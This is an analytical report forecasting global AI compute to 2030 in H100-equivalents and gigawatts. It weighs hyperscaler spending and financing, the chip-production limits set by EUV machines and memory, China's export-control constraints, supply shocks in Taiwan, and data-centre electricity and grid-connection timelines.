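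Oracle had already crossed when Epoch AI made the estimate, and Amazon was about to. If the trends continue, Google would cross in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

Google and Meta reached that point sooner. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, and Google's was worse than usual because it paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for TPU sales. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down 70% from a year earlier.

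These companies can still spend more than they take in, because they have savings and can borrow or sell shares. On 1 June 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, priced an $84.75 billion share offering, with another $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis remain profitable, partly because they spread the cost of a chip over several years when calculating profit.

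The next table shows how much the spending path matters. Every row starts from $730 billion of capex by the four companies and world sales of 33 million H100e in 2026. Under the table's assumptions, price-performance improves 30% a year and other buyers' spending changes in proportion to the four companies' spending.

| Capex after 2026 | Capex in 2030 | Total sold by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 23% a year, so chip sales stay flat | $0.26 trillion | 190 million H100e |
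| Stays at the 2026 level | $0.73 trillion | 320 million |
| Reaches $1.04 trillion in 2027, then stays there | $1.04 trillion | 430 million |
| Grows 23% a year, like operating cash flow | $1.7 trillion | 540 million |
| Grows 42% a year | $3.0 trillion | 830 million |
| Grows 70% a year | $6.1 trillion | 1.4 billion |
| Grows 92% a year, so chip sales grow 2.5 times | $10 trillion | 2.2 billion |

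Assuming flat chip sales is very pessimistic, because spending would have to fall by almost two-thirds in four years. If spending stays flat, total AI compute still grows 16-fold from 2025 to 2030.

Hyperscalers could roughly fund the 23% row by spending all their operating cash flow, leaving nothing for dividends or share buybacks. Anything above it requires outside money or faster growth in their income. Analysts expect some of both. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, found that in July 2026 analysts raised their forecasts of hyperscalers' operating cash flow over the next five years, but raised their capex forecasts by more.

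### Borrowing against Anthropic's future revenue

Anthropic has relied on outside money from the start of its data-centre programme. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Investors have since provided nearly $50 billion of debt for the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

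About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google TPUs that will draw more than 1 GW. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining losses.

The lenders fall into three groups:

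| Debt | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders without Broadcom's support charge 2.75 percentage points more than the middle group, partly because they are also last in line for repayment. On $24 billion, the same difference would add about $660 million a year in interest. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic could probably pay the higher rate. It is much less certain that investors would lend $24 billion without Broadcom's support.

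The buildings are financed similarly. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply their capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost about $700 billion, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers will spend in 2026. The trade publication Forkast has since counted $71 billion of Anthropic-linked chip-lease debt raised within two months.

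The case is good evidence that lenders will finance one fast-growing developer's chips, but weaker evidence that they will do so for the whole industry, because the backing comes from companies that profit from the same AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as lenders called on it to cover Anthropic's debts. A supplier can guarantee only a limited amount of debt before investors start to doubt that it could pay.

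Some investors are already more cautious. Jefferies noted that the extra interest companies pay on their bonds and the price of insurance against default had both risen noticeably. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the capex race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the main bottleneck, rather than compute. These companies rent out AI chips and lack the hyperscalers' profits, so money may well limit them more than it limits Anthropic, which has backing from Google and Broadcom.

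### Can spending keep growing this fast?

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that frontier developers could not keep expanding their compute at recent rates for long unless the economy were transformed. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's stock has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

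Once they use nearly all of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Quadrupling it every year would then require capital spending to roughly triple every year, even with chips becoming 30% more cost-effective annually. Epoch AI thinks such growth from a base of about $1 trillion would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

The same problem arises for the world total at slower rates. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. The four companies' $6.1 trillion in the 70% row would be 5–6% of today's world output. If chip sales grew 2.5 times a year, they would require about $10 trillion in 2030. If they grew 3.3 times a year, they would require about $30 trillion, which is close to current US GDP. It is therefore hard to believe that there will be 7.8 billion H100e in 2030 unless AI greatly enlarges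 the economy or chips become cheaper much faster than they have so far.

The main reply is that customers are spending on AI at a rate few people expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That revenue can pay for many chips, and its growth encourages investors to fund more.

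The revenue this spending requires depends on how long the equipment lasts. Google expects servers and networking equipment to last six years and data centres between seven and forty. If 65% of capex goes to equipment lasting six years and 35% to buildings lasting twenty, and investors want a 6% return, each $1 trillion of capex requires payments of about $160 billion a year.

If capex grew 42% a year, the four companies would spend $8.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, and by 2030 they would need about $1.4 trillion a year to pay for it. At 70% growth, they would spend $13.8 trillion and need $2.2 trillion a year. These amounts exclude electricity and staff. Not all the capex is for AI, so advertising and ordinary cloud services will cover part of the cost.

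OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to nearly double every year until August 2030 to reach $1.4 trillion, and slightly more than double every year to reach $2.2 trillion. Both rates are well below the growth of the past three years, but companies this large rarely keep growing so fast. You and Bye describe a typical slowdown, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% growth, and then to 20–30%. If revenue triples in the year to August 2027 and then follows that pattern, it will reach about $1.2 trillion in August 2030. That is somewhat short of the $1.4 trillion that 42% capex growth requires, and little more than half of the $2.2 trillion that 70% growth requires.

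The slowdown may have started. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. You and Bye warn that this is weak evidence because the dates and amounts are uncertain. They also note that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so the combined figure does not accurately measure what customers pay.

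You and Bye are unsure whether coding agents caused a single burst of growth or whether each major improvement in AI will bring its own. If there was only one burst, capex growth of 70% a year to 2030 would be very hard to pay for. If better models keep opening new markets, such as automating office work beyond programming, revenue could keep tripling for longer. At that rate it would reach about $8.5 trillion in August 2030, enough to pay for any path in the spending table. However, You and Bye do not consider indefinite tripling a reasonable forecast.

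## How many AI chips can be made by 2030?

Manufacturers could probably raise total sales to between 560 million and 830 million H100e by the end of 2030, depending mainly on how much of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity goes to AI. Sales almost certainly cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year until then, because by 2029 AI would need the full output of every EUV lithography machine in the world, leaving nothing for phones, laptops or ordinary servers.

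### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors for most AI chips. It prints circuits on silicon wafers 30 cm across and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Memory makers such as SK Hynix produce DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and stack it to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the HBM into one unit. TSMC and the memory makers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

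A bottom-up forecast estimates how many chips each stage of production could supply and takes the lowest figure. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

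TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity is roughly 150,000 wafers a month, according to the same interview. If all of it went to AI, that would be enough for 33 GW a year. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, and expected wafers not to limit AI until after 2027. Wafers became a limit sooner than that. By March 2026 Nvidia was TSMC's largest customer and, according to Patel, TSMC had told Google that it could supply only 5–10% more wafers for 2026. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months.

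Packaging capacity is quicker to expand. TSMC's grew by a factor of about 2.5 in 2024, and the company then planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. AI already uses most of this capacity, so little can be diverted from other products. Enverus, an energy research firm, considers packaging the main near-term bottleneck, but Patel thinks wafers and memory have mostly replaced it.

Packages are also getting bigger. The largest die that a lithography machine can print is about 850 mm². According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size from 5.5 times that area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a wafer can fit the silicon bases for 15 of the largest 2026 packages, but for fewer than six of the largest 2028 packages. Part of any expansion will therefore go toward larger chips rather than more chips.

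Memory may be harder to expand. HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. In *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, the blogger upcurious expects AI to use 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026 and argues that memory makers have run out of factory space for new equipment. Dean wrote in 2025 that SK Hynix was planning for growth of about 1.6 times a year. Nvidia, which takes about half of the world's HBM, is reducing the memory specification of its flagship 2027 GPU because of cost and shortages.

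Chip designers cannot easily switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM. One stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 trillion bytes a second. Ordinary DRAM connected along the same stretch of the processor's edge would deliver at most 0.13 trillion, so the processor would spend far more time waiting for data.

### ASML's expansion

In March 2026 Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year and just over 100 a year by 2030. ASML has since raised its plans. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028, which would pass 100 a year two years earlier than Patel expected.

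By July 2026, ASML's customers had booked nearly all its EUV capacity through 2027, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. In October, ASML said that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and that it was looking for ways to exceed its 2028 target. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030.

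ASML can raise output for now without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* describes one way to do this, which is to build and test each machine in 15 or 16 weeks instead of 22. Going much further would require ASML's suppliers to expand too. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel thinks it probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them, all highly specialised. ASML also has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer and reassemble it there, which takes many months.

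Plenty of money is available to pay for expansion. The EUV machines needed for one gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre and its contents cost about $50 billion. Patel says companies along the supply chain have been slow to respond because they have lived through earlier booms and busts and do not believe the AI developers' demand forecasts. If he is right, the limit on machines in 2030 depends partly on whether suppliers come to believe those forecasts, and ASML's revisions in 2026 suggest that it is starting to believe them.

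### The AI 2027 production model

Dean's model, published in April 2025, divides growth in chip production into two parts:

growth in H100e produced = growth in total chip area × growth in performance per area

Dean expected packaging and HBM production lines to double each year, but more complicated designs to slow them by a factor of 1.2, so total chip area would grow about 1.65 times a year. For performance per area, Dean compared the H100 with a projection for Rubin, which would be six times as fast with 2.4 times the area. That is a gain of 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year. Multiplying 1.65 by 1.35 gives combined growth of 2.23 times a year, which Dean rounded to 2.25.

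The table shows the model's main figures, with area measured in H100-sized chips. The last column gives the estimates from chip sales described earlier.

| Year | Chip area made | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | H100e made | Total, end of year | Total from sales data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.90 | 5 million | 8.5 million | |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | about 20 million |
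| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | about 50 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million | |

The model's projections have been mostly accurate, although the one for 2026 was somewhat too low. If sales grow by a factor of only 1.5 in 2027, the total will reach Dean's figure of 100 million by the end of that year.

Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip area to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If performance per area kept improving 1.35x a year, production would grow 1.69x a year, from 60 million H100e in 2027 to about 290 million in 2030. That would bring the total to about 660 million.

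The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also had a figure of 435 GW for 2030. That figure is hard to reconcile with the slowdown in Dean's text. In the model, the power needed per H100e falls by about 18% a year between 2024 and 2027. If that rate continued, 660 million H100e would need only about 260 GW. Reaching 435 GW would take much faster growth in chip area.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

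A newer forecast is lower than 435 GW. In June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues published a compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI. They project that compute will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. They expect annual growth to slow from 2.2 times now to 1.25 times in 2031, mainly because EUV machines limit chip production.

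According to a preview draft from May 2026, the AI Futures Project now forecasts 300 GW by 2030, about 30% below its earlier forecast of 435 GW. The project had still not published this revision as of 11 June. Juijn and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the revised forecast and extended it by one year, to 373 GW. Because their forecast is based largely on the project's revision, the two should not count as independent evidence.

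The total depends heavily on when growth slows. If growth fell in equal steps from 2.2 times in 2026 to 1.25 times in 2031, the total would reach about 700 GW. To end at 370 GW, most of the slowdown has to come early. Growth of 2.2 times would add 36 GW in 2026. Reaching 300 GW by the end of 2030 would then require adding an average of only 58 GW a year from 2027, so annual output in gigawatts would grow little after that.

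That is a pessimistic view of the later years. ASML's plans imply that the number of EUV machines will roughly double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. AI chip production would stay nearly flat over that period only if AI's share of the machines' time fell or something else, such as memory or electricity, became the limit.

### Testing the EUV ceiling

Juijn and colleagues checked their forecast against the most that EUV machines could produce, using Patel's estimates. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. The 5-nanometre wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million passes per gigawatt. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5:

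AI chips made per year (GW) = EUV machines × AI's share of their time ÷ 3.5

Juijn and colleagues assume about 700 machines by 2031 and calculate that these could make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the number of machines rises steadily from 275 at the beginning of 2026 to 700 at the end of 2031, the average is 488, which is enough to make 836 GW of chips over the six years.

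If half of the machines' time goes to AI chips, the ceiling falls to 390–430 GW. The 370 GW forecast includes 30 GW that already existed, so it requires about 340 GW of new chips, or 41% of the 836 GW.

Several of these assumptions look too cautious. Adding 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 would bring the total to about 755 by the end of 2030, more than Juijn and colleagues assume for the end of 2031. Patel also leaves out speed improvements, although ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use. If every machine handled 5% more wafers each year, output per machine would be about 22% higher in 2030 than in 2026.

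Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt may also be too high. One gigawatt of IT power runs about 480,000 GB200s. Each has two processor dies of at most 850 mm², so the dies would fill about 11,500 wafers with no waste. Even if manufacturing defects and wafer edges wasted half the area, the GPUs would need 23,000 wafers, well under half of Patel's figure. Rubin GPUs also have two main dies, and other processors and network chips probably explain only part of the difference. Halving Patel's figure would cut the EUV passes per gigawatt from 2 million to 1.45 million and raise the ceiling by nearly 40%.

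Another check supports Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt. Enverus estimates that AI took 20–25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025. With about 250 machines in use, AI's share would be enough to make 14 to 18 GW of chips at Patel's rate. The 13.3 million H100e sold that year would draw 11 GW of IT power if they were all GB200s and 19 GW if they were all H100s. Patel's figure is therefore a reasonable central value, but it could easily be wrong by a third.

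AI's future share is the largest uncertainty. Enverus expects it to rise only to about 30% by 2030, with most of AI's growth coming from new machines. Juijn and colleagues assume 50% for their upper bound. AI developers can outbid most other customers, which favours a higher share, but chipmakers have reason to keep supplying phone and computer companies in case AI demand falls.

### What the ceiling allows by 2030

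The next table converts EUV capacity into H100e. It starts with 275 machines and follows ASML's delivery plan, with deliveries staying at 110 a year after 2028. AI's share of EUV capacity starts at 25% in 2026, which reproduces the earlier projection of 33 million H100e sold that year, and then rises evenly. The efficiency of new chips starts at the GB200's 1.21 million H100e per gigawatt in 2025 and improves by 25% a year, slightly slower than it improved from the H100 to the GB200.

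| AI's share of EUV capacity in 2030 | AI chips made, 2026–30 | Total sold by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 GW | 560 million H100e |
| 50% | 280 GW | 830 million |
| 75% | 390 GW | 1.2 billion |

The total depends as much on how fast compute per gigawatt improves as on the share. In the 50% row, improvement of 15% a year would give 600 million H100e, while Dean's 35% would give 1.1 billion.

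These limits rule out the fastest of the earlier sales projections. If sales grew 2.5 times every year, AI chips would take 64% of EUV capacity in 2028, slightly more than all of it in 2029 and about 175% in 2030. The projection in which growth slows to 1.4 times and reaches 800 million H100e fits the limits much better, because it would need about 45% of EUV capacity from 2028.

An estimate based on memory supply matches the slowing projection for 2028. Epoch AI estimates from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nvidia could make 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. The 2026 figure is about 70% of the 33 million H100e projected for all designers that year. If Nvidia kept that share, world production in 2028 would be roughly 140 million H100e.

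Later years would strain memory supply more. Production in the 50% row reaches 100 GW in 2030, which would take 17 million DRAM wafers at Patel's rate. upcurious estimates that the 22 GW made in 2026 uses 20% of the world's DRAM wafers. If so, 17 million is about 90% of the DRAM wafers made in 2026, and the 30% row would need a little over half of them in 2030. Memory makers have time to build factories before 2030, but would need to start most of them by 2027 or 2028.

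Enverus forecasts that 25 GW of AI chips will be made in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW, compared with 60 GW in the 30% row. Much of the gap may be because Enverus counts only the power of the chips, not of all the IT equipment. Its figure for 2023 is 1.2 GW, which is close to the 1.4 GW that Dean's estimate of 2 million H100e implies for the chips alone, and well below the 2.9 GW it implies for all the IT equipment. If Enverus does count only the chips, its 25 GW would be roughly 50 GW of IT power.

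Chipmakers could add some capacity by returning to older factories that do not need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but warns that the loss in performance would be larger than the chips' peak speeds suggest. Older processes fit less computing power onto each die, so a model has to be spread over more chips, and sending data between chips is much slower than moving it within one.

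### China under export controls

US export controls keep EUV machines out of China and, since December 2024, have restricted its imports of HBM. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older deep ultraviolet machines and has to expose each layer several times, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI expects it to remain limited to processes of roughly 5 to 7 nanometres until at least 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process.

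Processor wafers are no longer the main limit on chip production for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to produce millions of its Ascend dies.

HBM is much scarcer. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026 shows how the company is working around the shortage:

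| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips provide only 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The stockpile should run out in 2026. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only about 11 million H100e.

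Chinese memory production is growing quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, could raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. As memory becomes less scarce, weak processors become a bigger limit on China's AI chips than memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI gets nearly the same figure for 2027, though both estimates rely on the companies' published plans.

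Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030 in Epoch AI's optimistic case, which has Chinese HBM wafers increasing 18-fold between 2026 and 2030. That would be 3–5% of world production in the 50% row above. Other Chinese designers would add to this, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Even a large error in the estimate for China would therefore hardly change the world total.

China's share of AI compute is larger when measured in gigawatts than in H100e because its chips use more power for the same work. Juijn and colleagues assume that its share in gigawatts will rise from about 11% now to 15% by 2031. Its share in H100e is only about 5% today and would be about 7% by 2031 if the ratio between the two shares stayed the same. These shares include imported chips as well as China's own.

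China could catch up later. Patel expects that by 2030 it will make deep ultraviolet machines without foreign parts and have working EUV machines, but not many of them. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits from 2030, which would raise density without EUV. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028.

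### Taiwan and other supply shocks

All the forecasts above assume that Taiwan keeps producing chips. Dean puts TSMC's share of AI chip production at about 90%, and Taiwan dominates packaging too. A war, blockade or major earthquake could stop most of the world's supply at once, and replacement factories would take years to build.

The effect of a stoppage in Taiwan on 2030 depends mainly on how quickly production recovers. The table uses the 50% row above and assumes that the stoppage removes 90% of the world's new AI chips.

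| Event | Total sold by end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| No disruption | 830 million H100e |
| Taiwan stops for all of 2028, then output returns to the planned level | 720 million |
| ASML delivers no EUV machines in 2028 | 710 million |
| Taiwan stops for all of 2028, then growth resumes a year late | 470 million |
| Taiwan stops from 2028 to 2030 | 190 million |

A one-year stoppage reduces the total by only 13% if factories return immediately to their planned output, because most of the chips are made in 2029 and 2030. If expansion also stops for that year, the total falls by 43%. Delayed expansion is more realistic, since a crisis serious enough to close TSMC's factories would probably also delay deliveries of new equipment.

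Losing a year of EUV machines would do as much damage as the short stoppage in Taiwan, but the damage would build slowly. Chipmakers would keep using the machines they have, and production would fall short of plan by 11% in 2028 and 19% in 2029. ASML has few alternatives if a key supplier fails. The light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, and the mirrors from Zeiss.

Chips already in data centres would keep running through any of these events. Owners would probably keep old chips for longer because new ones would be scarce.

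## How much AI compute can be powered by 2030?

Data centres could probably power between 300 million and one billion H100e by the end of 2030. The low end assumes 150 GW of AI data centres and 0.5 kW per H100e, and the high end assumes 300 GW and 0.3 kW. Chip production would allow 560–830 million, so electricity may be a tighter limit than chips. The main difficulty is the time it takes to connect new sites to the grid.

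### From the chip to the whole data centre

Facility power is IT power plus cooling and electrical losses. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so the facility uses about 2.5 times as much power as its GPUs.

The table shows the power per H100e at each level. The GB200's facility figure comes from OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 0.3 GW was running. Its site records show about 250,000 H100e there that spring, which works out to 1.2 kW each. The GB200's chip figure is 40% of the facility figure.

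| Power per H100e | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 0.70 kW | 0.48 kW |
| IT power | 1.45 kW | 0.83 kW |
| Whole facility | 1.6–2.5 kW | 1.2 kW |

Three published figures for late 2025 seem to conflict, but each covers a different level.

| Published figure | What it covers | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 GW for 15 million H100e | Chips alone | about 0.7 kW |
| 1.9 GW for OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e | Probably IT power | 1.1 kW |
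| About 30 GW for all AI chips, or 20 million H100e | Whole facilities | 1.5 kW |

Epoch AI calculated the 30 GW by multiplying the number of chips sold by their rated power and by 2.5. The chips alone would so draw 12 GW, which is consistent with the first figure once the extra quarter of sales is included. At OpenAI's 1.1 kW per H100e, the same 20 million H100e would draw 22 GW of IT power.

Juijn and colleagues take the world's AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026 to be about 30 GW, but this figure is the power that every chip sold by then would need at full load. Probably only 12–16 million H100e were running, and they would have needed 18–24 GW.

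On these figures, facility power is about 1.4 times IT power, which is what the chip-production forecasts count. If half of the world's EUV capacity goes to AI by 2030, manufacturers could make 280 GW of chips from 2026 to 2030, and those chips would need about 390 GW of data centres.

### What a gigawatt will hold

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same building can hold more compute. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the gain at 30–40% a year for leading chips but says progress is gradually slowing.

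Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centres imply a similar rate. Since 2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power has doubled every ten. Compute has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so compute per watt has risen about 43% a year.

A planned Meta site suggests the gains will continue for at least another generation of chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus to have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 1.7 GW for the first phase of a new Meta data centre due by early 2028. If both figures describe the same phase, it will need 0.46 kW per H100e, less than 40% of what Abilene needs.

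The next table starts from the 1.5 kW that the average H100e needed at the end of 2025.

| Average facility power per H100e in 2030 | Improvement needed each year | Compute in 300 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | none | 200 million H100e |
| 0.75 kW | 15% | 400 million |
| 0.5 kW | 25% | 600 million |
| 0.3 kW | 38% | 1.0 billion |

The last row divides 300 million kW by 0.3 kW. This estimate is plausible but somewhat optimistic, because the whole fleet, including older chips, has to average 0.3 kW. Older chips will not raise the average much if production keeps growing, since most of the compute in 2030 will then be less than two years old. The slowdown in efficiency gains is a bigger concern. The chip-production forecasts assumed that efficiency improves by 25% a year, which gives an average of about 0.5 kW.

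### Putting the electricity forecasts on a common footing

Most headline forecasts cover all data centres, including those that run email, video streaming and banking. In the IEA's central projection, its Base Case, their electricity use roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) separates out the AI-focused sites, whose projected use triples from 155 TWh to 465 TWh. Even figures for past years depend on what analysts include. S&P Global's estimate for all data centres in 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's, partly because it counts cryptocurrency mining.

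Using 465 TWh in a year means drawing 53 GW on average. The data centres would need more capacity than that, because servers often run below full load and sites that open late in the year use little electricity that year. In 2025, AI-focused sites drew 18 GW on average, about 60% of the 30 GW that all chips sold by December would have needed. The same ratio in 2030 would imply about 90 GW of capacity, while a ratio of 70%, which is reasonable if growth slows, would imply about 75 GW.

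The IEA's forecast of server shipments implies a larger total. Its Base Case has about 20 GW of AI servers added each year by 2030, not counting cooling. If manufacturers shipped 20 GW every year from 2026 to 2030, they would add 100 GW of IT power, or 140 GW of facility power. The existing 30 GW would bring the total to 170 GW before retirements. The electricity forecast could still be right if shipments stay below 20 GW for most of the period, or if owners retire many servers and run the rest well below their maximum power.

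Even the IEA's shipment forecast looks low. The 33 million H100e projected for 2026 would draw about 22 GW of IT power, so manufacturers are probably already shipping as much a year as the IEA expects them to ship in 2030. The IEA argues that chips, grid connections and finance all limit near-term growth. It cites analysts' estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The memory limit is a good reason to expect slower growth until then, but a weak reason to expect it in 2029 and 2030, when new memory factories will be running.

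The IEA has kept to this outlook all year. In June, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, still described the IEA's projection to 2030 as close to the one from 2025. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the main scenarios in the agency's November *World Energy Outlook* also changed little, though they cover the whole energy system.

US forecasts have risen faster. In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, estimated the country's AI capacity at about 5 GW and forecast more than 50 GW by 2030, as the American Public Power Association reported. The 5 GW estimate was probably much too low. If about 70% of AI capacity is in the United States, the country had about 21 GW of the 30 GW total at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky more recently forecast 100 GW for 2030, which is slower growth than the recent trend,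 although Ostrovsky describes it as a continuation. Data-centre power has been doubling every year, and at that rate US capacity would grow from 21 GW to more than 100 GW by early 2028. Reaching 100 GW in 2030 requires growth of only 37% a year.

The highest forecasts come from estimates of chip supply. RAND, a US research institute, estimated that the world's AI data centres could need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The AI Futures Project's revised forecast of 300 GW is also based on estimates of chip supply.

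The table converts these forecasts to worldwide facility capacity on the assumption that 70% of AI capacity is in the United States, which is close to the share Juijn and colleagues expect for 2031.

| Forecast for 2030 | World AI capacity | Compute at 0.5 kW | Compute at 0.3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025: over 50 GW in the US | over 70 GW | over 140 million H100e | over 240 million |
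| IEA, from electricity use | 75–90 GW | 150–180 million | 250–300 million |
| Ostrovsky: 100 GW in the US | about 140 GW | 280 million | 470 million |
| IEA, from server shipments | up to 170 GW | 340 million | 570 million |
| AI Futures Project | 300 GW | 600 million | 1.0 billion |
| RAND, upper figure | 327 GW | 650 million | 1.1 billion |

RAND forecasts demand, meaning how much power the chips would need if their supply kept growing exponentially. The IEA tries to forecast what companies will actually build. The gap between the two figures therefore partly reflects how much the grid and other bottlenecks might hold AI back. It also reflects the IEA's cautious view of chip supply, and that part should shrink as chip sales exceed the IEA's forecast.

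### Why connecting to the grid takes so long

The world has enough electricity for AI. In the IEA's Base Case, all data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. But they cluster in a few places, and according to Our World in Data, they already use more than a quarter of the electricity in Virginia and more than a fifth in Ireland. Supplying another large site in a place like these can require new power plants, substations and transmission lines.

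Money rarely limits how much power AI developers can get. An advanced AI data centre, including its chips, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which the IEA puts at five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power plant. A developer who has spent $45 billion on a 1 GW site can afford to pay far more than usual for electricity to avoid leaving it idle. But paying more does not always bring the equipment sooner. The table combines the IEA's waiting times with Epoch AI's construction times.

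| What a new site needs | Typical wait | Latest start for use by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | up to 2 years | end of 2028 |
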